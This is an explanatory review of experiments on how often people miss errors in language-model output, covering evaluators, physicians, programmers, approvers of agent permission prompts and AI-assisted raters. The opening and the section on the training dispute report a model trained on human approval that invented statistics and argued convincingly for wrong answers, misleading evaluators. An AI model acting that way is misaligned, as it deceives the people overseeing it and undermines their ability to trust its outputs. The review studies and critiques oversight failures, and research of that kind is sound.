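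In the reading task, the trained model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up.

Both models dated from 2023 and were small, with about seven billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The miss rates apply to those models' mistakes, and current models make different ones.

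### The dispute over the training

Wen and colleagues attributed their results to a standard training procedure in their paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and disputed this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), a blog post published through ICLR 2026.

Chandna and colleagues found two major faults in the reading task. The reward models never saw the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding plausible but not for being true. The model in training saw only the beginning of the passage. When Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to settle the question, it classified 86–88% as insufficient. Without that information, a model can learn to argue well for a guess but not to answer correctly. When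 they ran the original code themselves, the trained model gave the same letter (A or B) for about 98% of questions.

The programming task had a milder version of the problem. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that evaluators found hard to read. But Chandna and colleagues doubted that this explained most of the effect on programs.

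Chandna and colleagues then corrected and reran one of the three set-ups, the reading task with Chatbot Arena preferences. They supplied the whole passage to both models, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and instructed the model to reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it fell from about 52% to about 50%. To isolate the effect of the missing text, they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the newer model or the new instructions must account for part of the difference. They had computing resources for only a few runs and did not repeat the part with human evaluators.

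Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward models were intentional. They argued that real evaluators with little time cannot check a long text either, and that a reward model without the passage imitates such an evaluator. They added that many developers shorten texts to save computing power, and that they had never instructed or rewarded the model to deceive people. The comparison to evaluators with little time is weak for this experiment, because the evaluators they hired had the passage and could search it. Chandna and colleagues also point out that the paper did not mention these choices.

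The claim that ordinary training causes the rise in misses is therefore unsupported for the reading task and uncertain for programming. This conclusion fits an additional experiment in the original paper, in which Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for actual correctness and evaluators' misses rose far less. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval can give models an incentive to mislead people, but they object that this experiment provides little evidence of how often that happens.

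The critique does not affect the count of evaluators' verdicts. Evaluators who could read the passage or run the program accepted 30–47% of wrong outputs before the disputed training and 48–70% after it. The lower range is the better guide to errors that nobody has optimised to look right, although the starting model for the reading task was odd because the released version answered B to 88.5% of questions. The upper range shows how often the same people can accept wrong output when a model has learned to sound convincing without being able to produce the right answer.

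### Answer length

A longer answer gives a checker more to verify but may also look more thorough. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured both effects using errors the models made on their own. Their 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers chose many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models answered only 50–63% correctly.

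The researchers scored these estimates by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. With the models' ordinary explanations, participants scored 0.59 to 0.60. In the simple version of signal detection theory, sensitivity (d') is √2 × z(AUC), so theirs was 0.3 to 0.4, compared with 1.9 for the hypothetical checker who caught 60% of errors with a 5% false alarm rate.

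In a further experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the models' explanations. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the shortest were a single sentence of about nine words stating the model's confidence. Participants thought an answer was more likely to be correct when its explanation was longer, but the extra length did not help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for single sentences, a difference the researchers do not consider meaningful.

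Most participants lacked expert knowledge, and the researchers told those with short-answer questions not to look anything up. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answer after seeing the model's, and chose the same one 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions, so disagreeing more often would not have helped them.

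Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, suggest that a medium length works best. They showed 24 professionals 15 answers by GPT-5 to items from a critical-thinking test. Eight answers were correct. In the other seven, the researchers had left the reasoning intact and planted an error in the final conclusion. They sorted the answers into three groups by length, which ranged from 42 to 150 words, and estimated these rates:

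| Length of answer | Wrong answers caught (95% confidence interval) | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% (13–42%) | 29% |
| Medium | 54% (36–71%) | 19% |
| Long | 31% (17–49%) | 21% |

The figures for medium answers look much better, but seven wrong answers spread over three groups leave only two or three per group, so one unusually easy error could produce the whole advantage. Friedman and colleagues also used answers at the lengths the model produced instead of writing each answer in three lengths, so they cannot separate the effect of length from that of content. Their statistical model allowed for differences between questions but apparently not between participants, which may make the intervals too narrow.

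The low catch rates overall are more informative than the differences between answer lengths. Participants needed no outside knowledge to catch these errors, because the conclusion contradicted the reasoning printed above it. Some participants remarked on the contradiction, but the group still accepted about 70% or more of the wrong conclusions on short and long answers.

### Lay readers and fabricated statements

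In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how well people notice planted fabrications in a chatbot's answers to general questions, which readers usually can't check by searching a given passage or running a program. They had GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 write an accurate answer, a slightly false one and a grossly false one to each of 54 questions, and verified the errors by hand and with language models. One question was what happens if you swallow gum. The slightly false answer included the claim that gum can often block the intestines, and the grossly false one included the claim that it wraps around the organs and causes uncontrollable laughter.

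The 560 participants, all living in the United States, each rated nine answers from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). Some saw only the answers, some also saw three Google results, and some had to run a search themselves.

| Average accuracy rating | Accurate answers | Slightly false answers | Grossly false answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
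| Results shown | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Without search results, readers rated slightly false answers only 0.32 points below accurate ones, and they rated even grossly false answers at the middle of the scale. Nahar and colleagues did not ask readers for a verdict, so these averages cannot be converted into a miss rate.

Search results lowered readers' ratings of false answers but not of accurate ones, so they helped readers tell the two apart instead of just making them more suspicious. The improvement was modest, even though about 91% of the search results contained a correct answer. Readers on average still rated slightly false answers above the midpoint of the scale.

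A later experiment with newer models found a similar gap. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, had 599 people rate accurate and fabricated answers written by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Accurate answers scored about 0.8 points higher on a five-point scale. The gap was 0.93 for people whose questionnaire responses showed a low need for definite answers and 0.72 for those with a high need. Participants were also more satisfied with fabricated answers than with refusals, although they rated the fabrications as less accurate than genuine answers. Training a model on users' satisfaction could therefore reward fabrication even when users partly recognize it.

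People detect errors much better in some tasks. In *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026), a study of brain signals, 27 participants each judged whether 120 items contained fabricated content and were right 84.3% of the time. They recognised 86% to 91% of fabrications, depending on whether the false detail concerned an attribute, an entity or a relation. All three rates are above the overall accuracy, so participants must have done worse on the accurate items, and they may have caught some fabrications because they were inclined to call items fabricated.

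## Experiments with professionals checking work-like output

Professionals who check a draft know the field better than the evaluators in the experiments above, and they have often met the patient or written the surrounding code. But they also have other work waiting. In several studies that recorded what people send, sign or approve in tasks that resemble their jobs, miss rates ranged from about one in ten to more than eight in ten.

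### Physicians answering patients' messages

Many patients in the United States can message their doctor through an online portal. More than 100 health systems use generative AI to support clinicians' inboxes, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether physicians correct errors in AI-drafted replies. They gave 20 practising primary care physicians from 13 sites in the Baltimore–Washington area 18 patient messages each, with drafted replies that the physicians could edit before "sending".

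Four of the drafts contained errors. One misspelled the name of a medication, and another gave outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave generic advice about stomach viruses in reply to a message about a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians missed each error, according to the medical reference service epocrates. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that physicians missed the errors in two thirds of the erroneous drafts on average. Only one physician corrected all four. Since 15 physicians missed the ketoacidosis, the average implies that about 13 missed each of the other errors. Physicians therefore missed the misspelling about as often as the possible blood clot. Four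 of the 18 drafts contained errors, so a miss rate of two thirds means that about 15% of the messages the physicians sent were still wrong.

Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent each erroneous draft without edits. At least four more must have edited the draft but left the error in. Edits are therefore weak evidence that somebody checked a draft properly.

Afterwards, 75% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were safe to use, 80% that they reduced mental workload, and 90% that they were trustworthy. Only one physician had corrected every error, so at least 14 of the 15 who considered the drafts safe had sent at least one faulty reply. The drafts may well have reduced workload, but a physician can also save effort by reading less closely.

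Biro and colleagues suggest several reasons for the misses, including automation bias, fatigue, and a loss of vigilance because most drafts were fine. Their miss rate does not show which of these is right, because no physicians wrote replies without drafts for comparison.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan, did include a comparison group. The 44 participants were physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half received error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of participants consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

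The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the group with error-free advice and 76.1% in the group whose advice contained planted errors in some cases. If both groups did equally well on the cases with good advice, physicians were right in about 62% of the cases with bad advice, so the planted errors lowered their accuracy on those cases by nearly 30 percentage points.

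This effect is smaller than the two-thirds miss rate in the messaging study might suggest, even though the course did not fully protect the physicians from it. They had more than 12 minutes per case and could consult other references. They also had to state their own diagnosis, which a physician approving a drafted reply can skip.

Experience may also help people catch errors, though the best evidence comes from an experiment that didn't use language model output. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among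 very experienced ones.

### Approving an agent's commands

Someone who approves an agent's next step has much less to do per item, since they only read a command and allow or block it. In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment on this with 1,053 paid testers recruited by a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the vendor was recording. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

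The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands. The classifier behind Anthropic's automatic filter blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two blocked a command, which is enough to reconstruct the full table:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
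| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers' blocks had been independent of the classifier's, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands it allowed, but they stopped six. Adding these testers as a second check after the classifier would have raised the share of blocked commands from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. This drop is consistent with people approving more automatically as they see more prompts. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. If some testers reached 50 prompts before the dangerous command appeared because they were rushing, part of the drop would come from their habits rather than the length of the session.

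Anthropic published the experiment to justify replacing manual approval with the classifier as the default in Claude Code, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, and may have worried less about letting an agent delete a test database than a real one. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

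The article gives no false-alarm rate for the testers, so their sensitivity is unknown. If they rejected 3% of harmless prompts, the rate at which Claude Code users reject permission prompts of any kind, their d' would be about 0.8 and their criterion c about 1.5, a strong tendency to approve. If they also rejected 13.6% of harmless prompts, d' would be zero and their rejections would be no better than random. The large number of testers makes 13.6% a precise estimate, but only of how people behave in this artificial situation.

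### Reviews that removed most errors

The most favourable result for reviewing model-written drafts comes from an emergency department in Seoul. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, Song, Park and colleagues (2025) had six emergency physicians write discharge notes for 50 past cases in a simulated records system. The physicians first wrote every note themselves. After an hour's break, they edited drafts for the same cases in a different order. The drafts came from a small language model that the hospital had trained on its own records. The median time per note fell from 69.5 seconds to 32 seconds.

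The researchers searched the 50 drafts for errors and found one fabrication, a passage that recorded a splint and a dressing nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the one who left it in had the least experience.

This is a catch rate of 83%, but it is based on how six people handled one error. The physicians also had an unusual advantage, because they had written their own note on the same patient shortly before. In ordinary use, they would see the draft before writing anything themselves, although they would know the patient from the actual visit.

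Song and colleagues also found six omissions in the drafts. The physicians' handwritten notes lacked the missing items in 21 of 36 instances, and the researchers conclude that the items were probably unimportant. They do not report how often the physicians added the items to the drafts, so the study gives no catch rate for omissions, only for its one fabrication.

Editing can also damage a correct draft. Three other emergency physicians, who didn't know how each note was produced, scored the unedited drafts slightly higher for correctness than the edited versions (4.45 against 4.38 out of 5). The edits mainly made the notes more concise. The difference in correctness is tiny and the raters agreed poorly on it, but the scores don't suggest that the physicians' changes made the notes more accurate on average.

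In another hospital study, more errors seem to have remained after editing. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, residents (doctors in specialist training) edited summaries of hospital stays, some written by a model and some by physicians. Senior physicians then judged that the edited model drafts contained more confabulations than the edited physician drafts, by about one point on a ten-point scale. Most of these were minor, such as events in the wrong order. The residents had made over 20% fewer edits to the model's drafts, although those drafts were longer.

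A more impressive figure appears in reviews of medical AI. In *For the record*, O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) discuss tools that transcribe a consultation and use a language model to draft the clinical note, and they write that human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. The figures come from Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*. Physicians dictated those notes in 2016 and speech-recognition software transcribed them, so the figures don't show how well people check drafts written by an instruction-tuned language model.

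The percentages also refer to notes, not errors, and two different groups did the reviewing. Professional transcriptionists edited the text first, and the physicians then reviewed and signed it:

| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error (of 217) | Clinically significant errors |
|---|---|---|
| Speech-recognition output | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
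| After the physician signed | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

The transcriptionists reduced the errors by 91%. The physicians then reduced the remaining errors by about half, though these were probably harder to find, since a professional had already missed them. Both are net figures, so an editor who fixes ten errors and introduces one is counted as having fixed nine.

Physicians left some obvious problems in the notes they signed. Transcriptionists mark words they cannot make out with question marks and a blank, which the physician is supposed to fill in. Zhou and colleagues found 16 signed notes that still contained these marks, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant. The physicians are unlikely to have read those notes carefully, if they read them at all.

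Even the two annotators who produced the reference answers overlooked errors. They compared the notes with a careful transcript of the recording, and on a subset that both marked, each missed about a fifth of the errors the other found. Most errors that only one of them found were minor changes to ordinary words.

### Programmers, journalists and lawyers

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) is one of the few experiments in this group to measure both how often people reject correct output and how often they accept incorrect output. In it, 86 Python programmers judged assertions written by a model, which are lines of code stating a condition that should hold, for example that a sorted list is as long as the original. The programmers accurately judged 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones, and they were about equally confident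 in both cases.

The miss rate was 51% and the false-alarm rate was 26%, which gives a d' of about 0.6 and a criterion of about 0.3, a mild tendency to accept. The programmers' main difficulty was therefore telling correct output from incorrect output, not excessive trust.

Errors that cause no visible failure are a particular problem when people oversee coding agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) summarises a controlled study in which 36 participants ran generic checks instead of tests that could have exposed these errors, and missed them while feeling confident. The programmers in the experiment by Wen and colleagues had a similar problem with their own tests.

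The amount of checking someone does is therefore a poor substitute for a catch rate. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), which gave people correct, silently defective and visibly failing output from a coding agent, makes this point about its own activity logs. Participants may think hard while clicking very little, or click constantly while checking superficially. The paper also notes that its tasks lacked the scale and uncertainty of real software development.

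*The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025) presents a case study of two journalists who used AI to turn articles into scripts for short news videos. The AI introduced four of the six major errors and five of the eight minor ones in the scripts, and the journalists had not caught them before filming. These fractions are the AI's share of the remaining errors, not miss rates, because they leave out any AI errors the journalists caught.

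Many of the errors were faults of style, such as empty dialogue or too few facts. One script contained a puzzling phrase about "training railings", and when an editor asked about it, the journalist answered, "The AI said it; I thought it was a thing." The journalist had noticed the phrase but assumed it was a real term because the model had used it. Someone who reasons this way will accept an error even after reading every word.

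The recent work on law does not measure how often lawyers miss errors. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, which shows that people file such errors but not what share they catch beforehand. The paper's experiment tested AI checkers on 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs with planted errors. GPT-5, working as an agent, caught 84.4% of the errors. Its F1 score, which combines the catch rate with the share of its warnings that were right, was 55.0%. These figures imply that only about four in ten of its warnings were right, so a lawyer using it would still have to look up many sound citations. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 law students in India and proposes studying practising advocates and judges next.

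### What could explain the spread

Five of the miss rates above come from situations in which somebody sent, signed, passed on or approved the output:

| Checkers | Errors | Work per item | Errors behind the figure | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid testers (Anthropic) | Clearly dangerous commands | Read a command and click | 1,053, one per tester | 86% |
| Primary care physicians (Biro and colleagues) | Misspelling, outdated advice, two missed emergencies | Read a message and edit the reply | 4, each seen by 20 people | About 67% |
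| Signing physicians (Zhou and colleagues) | Errors that a transcriptionist had left in | Read a note they had dictated | 41 | About 51% |
| Emergency physicians (Song and colleagues) | Invented procedures | Edit a note in about half a minute | 1, seen by 6 people | 17% |
| Transcriptionists (Zhou and colleagues) | Speech-recognition errors | Edit a note of about 500 words | 468 | About 9% |

These situations differ in so many ways that the table cannot isolate one cause. It does make some explanations more plausible than others.

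The two groups with the lowest miss rates had something to check the text against. The transcriptionists had the recording, and the emergency physicians had recently written about the same patient, so a draft that mentioned a splint contradicted what they remembered. The physicians answering messages had only the patient's description, and they had to work out the right explanation to notice that a stomach virus was the wrong one. The programmers judging assertions also had to work out what the code did.

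Omissions are even harder to catch, because the checker has to think of something that is not on the page. O'Kane and colleagues cite estimates that drafting tools leave out 3.45% of the sentences in a transcript and invent 1.47% of the sentences in a note. A study that measures only how well people remove inventions therefore covers the less common kind of error, although in the same estimates a larger share of inventions than of omissions could have caused major harm.

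However, the type of error does not fully explain why people fail to stop errors. The misspelled medication, the dangerous commands and the question marks in signed notes were all visible on the page, and people still accepted them.

Time per item does not explain the pattern well, since the emergency physicians worked fast and still removed the fabrication. The effort of making a correction can matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when the correction took extra work. But in the messaging study, physicians missed a misspelling and a possible blood clot about equally often, even though fixing the misspelling takes seconds and responding to the possible clot takes a new reply.

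It may matter more whether finding errors is the checker's main task. Transcriptionists are there to correct the text, but the paid testers had come for a coding study, and each permission prompt interrupted what they saw as their task. Permission prompts interrupt many real users of coding agents in the same way, which makes the low catch rate more believable despite the artificial setting.

If the prevalence effect applied here, people would miss the most errors where errors are rarest. That could help explain why the testers did so badly, since each saw one dangerous command among dozens of ordinary prompts. But the emergency physicians saw one fabrication in 50 drafts and caught it more often than the primary care physicians caught errors in four drafts out of 18. Because there was only one fabrication, the emergency physicians' result depends heavily on what the model invented. Someone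 who treated the patient would easily notice an invented splint, but an invented normal test result might have stayed in most of the notes.

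## Experiments on aids to checking: explanations, highlights and AI assistants

Because people miss many errors on their own, researchers and developers have tried adding aids to checking. Some interfaces show the source behind an answer or the model's reasoning. Others highlight doubtful words or use a second model to suggest answers or list faults. Experiments on these aids also have to score right and wrong outputs separately. In one of the largest experiments, people corrected about 40% fewer of the model's errors, yet overall accuracy hardly changed.

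### Suggested answers and subtasks

For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters on 3,957 items. Depending on the item, raters judged whether an agent's plan was unsafe, judged whether a model was being deceptive, or answered a factual question or reasoning problem. The researchers picked datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, so the items are harder for models than most everyday requests. At least three people judged each item in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the committee's answer.

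Raters worked alone, with suggested answers or with subtasks. For suggested answers, Anthropic's model Sonnet proposed up to three answers, each with a short rationale, and the rater chose the final answer. The researchers shuffled the suggestions and hid the model's confidence so that raters would not simply choose the suggestion with the highest confidence. For subtasks, Google's Gemini split the task into smaller questions and filled in the answers it was confident about, which the rater could edit. The rater answered the rest. Gemini then either split the unresolved parts further or combined everything into a final answer for the rater to review.

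Committees without help were right on 62.5% of items. Committees with suggested answers were right on 61.7%, and committees with subtasks on 64.5%. Shi and colleagues then separated the items by whether the same model, answering alone, had been right. On items that Sonnet got wrong, committee accuracy fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with suggested answers. On items that Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with subtasks. On items the models got right, it rose by 7.3 and 11.5 percentage points. Converted into correct answers per 1,000 items, the paper's percentages look like this:

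| Aid and items | Correct without help | Correct with help | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answers, 653 items Sonnet got right | 498 | 546 | +48 |
| Suggested answers, 347 items Sonnet got wrong | 127 | 71 | −56 |
| **Suggested answers, all 1,000** | **625** | **617** | **−8** |
| Subtasks, 634 items Gemini got right | 492 | 565 | +73 |
| Subtasks, 366 items Gemini got wrong | 133 | 80 | −53 |
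| **Subtasks, all 1,000** | **625** | **645** | **+20** |

The losses matter more for oversight than their size suggests, because a checker can improve the model's work only where the model is wrong.

Simply copying the model's answers on some items would produce nearly the same figures. If committees with suggested answers had replaced their own verdict with Sonnet's on a random 44% of items, their accuracy would have fallen to 20.6% on the items Sonnet got wrong, as it did, and risen to about 87% on the others, where it was actually about 84%. For subtasks, copying Gemini on 40% of items would have given 86.5% accuracy on the items Gemini got right, compared with the actual 89%.

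Whether such an aid raises overall accuracy also depends on how often the model is right. If suggested answers had the same effects with a model that was right 95% of the time, overall accuracy would rise by about six points, even though committees would still correct 44% fewer of the model's errors. A researcher who measured only overall accuracy would then recommend the aid.

Committees judging agents' plans without help recognised 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans. They recognised 81.2% with suggested answers and 84.9% with subtasks, so the miss rate rose from about 10% to 19% and 15% respectively. Accuracy on safe plans improved. One would expect both changes if the aids made people more willing to approve a plan.

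Offering raters several answers did little to protect them when the model's top suggestion was wrong. When Sonnet's top suggestion was wrong but another was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on a deception task and 16% of the time when judging which of two replies a user had preferred. Raters could not see the ranking, so they were not deferring to it. They may have found the wrong answer plausible for the same reasons the model did, or the rationale given for it may have persuaded them. The subtasks also left raters less to do than intended. On questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtask answers, so raters mostly reviewed them.

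Shi and colleagues describe their comparison as observational. They ran the conditions as separate studies in July and August 2026, and their records do not show that they assigned raters at random. Only 11 people judged the agents' plans without help, compared with 21 who had suggested answers and 43 who had subtasks. A few unusually careful people among the 11 could account for part of the difference. Each aid also used only one model, so the effect of the method cannot be separated from that of the model. On two of the datasets, the models could search the web when they answered alone but not when they assisted raters, so the answer a model gave alone is an imperfect guide to whether its advice was right.

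The team also found and corrected two faults in its data. Some questions had about seven unaided judgements each but only three aided ones, which made the unaided committees look better because larger committees are usually more accurate. On the cultural questions, the software had discarded 25.8% of the unaided answers because of their formatting, but almost none of the answers given with subtasks. Correcting this removed most of the apparent advantage of subtasks on those questions.

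### Source passages against explanations

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency CSIRO, compared three kinds of supporting information in a more controlled experiment. They randomly assigned 162 online participants to three groups of 54. Everyone checked 15 facts, such as a study's location or main finding, that a model had supposedly extracted from three articles on wildlife conservation. On average, 30% of the facts were wrong. The researchers had instructed the model to produce plausible errors and edited these to match the style of the correct answers.

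One group could open the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that a standard search method ranked most relevant to the answer. The last group saw a model's explanation of the answer but no source text.

The researchers report each group's accuracy and the share of answers it accepted (71.5%, 64.7% and 86.5%). These two figures are enough to recover the catch rate. Accuracy counts right answers accepted plus wrong answers caught, while acceptance counts right answers accepted plus wrong answers missed. Subtracting one from the other removes the right answers. With 30% of answers wrong and a catch rate of H,

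accuracy − acceptance = 0.3H − 0.3(1 − H), so H = (accuracy − acceptance + 0.3) / 0.6.

The last three columns of the table follow from this.

| Supporting information | Seconds per judgement | Accuracy | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected | Wrong share of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 74% | 9% | 11% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 83.1% | 81% | 16% | 9% |
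| Model's explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 40% | 2% | 21% |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, but the explanation group caught significantly fewer errors than either of the other groups. About a fifth of the answers it accepted were wrong. Its members were no less confident in their judgements than the other groups, and they trusted the AI that supplied the answers more (5.4 on a seven-point scale, against 4.1 and 4.3).

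In signal detection terms, the three groups had nearly the same sensitivity, with a d' of about 2.0 for the full article, 1.9 for the passages and 1.8 for the explanation. Their criterion differed much more, at 0.4, 0.1 and 1.2 respectively. The passages reduced the time taken by 28% without making people better or much worse at telling correct output from incorrect output. The explanation reduced it by 45% but made people far more inclined to accept the output. These values are approximate and come from group averages. Participants may also have followed the explanation without weighing any evidence, in which case the 40% catch rate partly reflects how often the explanation exposed the error.

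That was possible because the researchers instructed the model to justify each answer, right or wrong, although it sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong. They told participants, however, that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. Neutral instructions to the model might have led to fewer misses. The experiment is better evidence about one-sided explanations that look like independent checks than about explanations in general.

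Accuracy also depended on the form of the answer. For simple facts, such as a place, it was about the same in all three groups. For lists and summaries, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with the explanation. They were also somewhat more accurate than people with the passages, but that difference could be due to chance. If it is real, it is probably because three paragraphs can leave out something needed to check a summary.

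Irons and colleagues excluded responses from people who had not opened the supporting information. But people often leave linked sources unopened, according to research cited in *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026). The benefit of sources in practice therefore depends on how many people open them.

### Ways of showing a model's reasoning

Developers can also show how a model reached its answer. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) tested whether the format of this reasoning affects how well people check it. The researchers recruited 50 participants through announcements in university classes. They had GPT-5 solve arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats and kept only those it solved correctly in all six. They then planted one error in some of the solutions, either a wrong calculation or a false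 premise. Participants had to pick the faulty step or say there was none, and afterwards named the format they preferred.

| Format | What the reader sees | Preferred by | False alarms on correct solutions | Planted errors located |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | The answer without step-by-step reasoning | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Step by step | One sequence of steps | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
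| Majority of attempts | A solution whose answer won a vote among several attempts, with the level of agreement | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan and solution | A plan, then the steps that carry it out | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Subproblems | Smaller problems solved in order | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| Template | A general method, then its application | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

The gap between preference and performance was clearest for the plan format. It was the most popular format, but participants located only 57.1% of the errors in it and wrongly flagged nearly a fifth of the correct solutions. They also said they would rely on it more than on any other format except the step-by-step one. Nobody preferred the majority format, although participants located more errors and raised fewer false alarms with it than with the plan.

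Participants were partly right about the subproblem format. They chose it most often as the format that made errors easiest to locate, and they located 90.5% of the errors in it, the second-best result. But it also had the highest false-alarm rate, so Lim and colleagues treat the choice as a mismatch. Participants did not notice how often they saw errors that were not there. The step-by-step format had the best figures on both measures, and participants most often named it as the format that made errors easy to detect.

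Most of these percentages appear to rest on only 21 to 26 answers, so chance may explain many of the differences. The formats were also not tested in quite the same way. The researchers planted errors in the factual problems only for subproblems and templates, because the other formats were harder to edit cleanly. Participants who sensed that something was wrong but picked the wrong step were not counted as having located the error, so participants may have noticed errors more often than the last column suggests.

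### Highlighting likely errors

An early workplace test of highlighting gave encouraging results. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* (2024) described a field experiment by MIT and the consulting firm Accenture. *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* (Chakraborty, 2024) reports that 140 Accenture research professionals took part. They had 70 hours to write two summaries of company profiles, starting from text by ChatGPT, and could consult any source.

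The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three versions of the text. The first had no highlighting. The second marked possible errors in orange and listed omitted information in blue below the text. The third also marked text in purple if it matched the request and known sources.

Participants without highlighting missed 31% more errors than those with it in the first summary and 10% more in the second. These are relative differences, so the miss rates can't be worked out from them. Missing 31% more errors could mean a miss rate of about 13% instead of 10%, or about 65% instead of 50%. The figures for omissions are easier to interpret because they are absolute rates. Participants noticed 17% of omissions without highlighting, 54% with orange and blue highlighting, and 48% with all three colours. The gain is unsurprising, since the tool listed what was missing.

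Adding the purple marks slowed people down, with no sign of a benefit. People with all three colours took 43% and 61% longer than people without highlighting, while people with only orange and blue did not take significantly longer. But the tool was hypothetical and humans had helped produce the highlights, so the experiment indicates what fairly accurate highlights can do, not how well software could produce them. Chakraborty, an Accenture executive, and the people who wrote the article also had a reason to favour a tool from the company's own innovation centre.

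Later tests with automatic highlights were less encouraging. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), 400 online workers answered questions from a law-school admission test and estimated quantities, then saw advice from GPT-4o that was wrong half the time. In one condition, the researchers shaded words the model had given a low probability. On the law-school questions, participants with shading were more likely to keep their own answer when the advice was wrong. They also tended to keep it more often when the advice was right, though not significantly so, and their accuracy did not improve significantly. A fixed sentence reminding people to verify the advice worked better on these questions, but no aid improved the estimates.

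The quality of the highlights may explain part of the gap. A word may have a low probability because the model could easily have produced a harmless synonym instead, and a false name can have a high probability. Shading based on these probabilities will therefore mark some correct text and miss some errors, which may make readers more suspicious without helping them find the errors.

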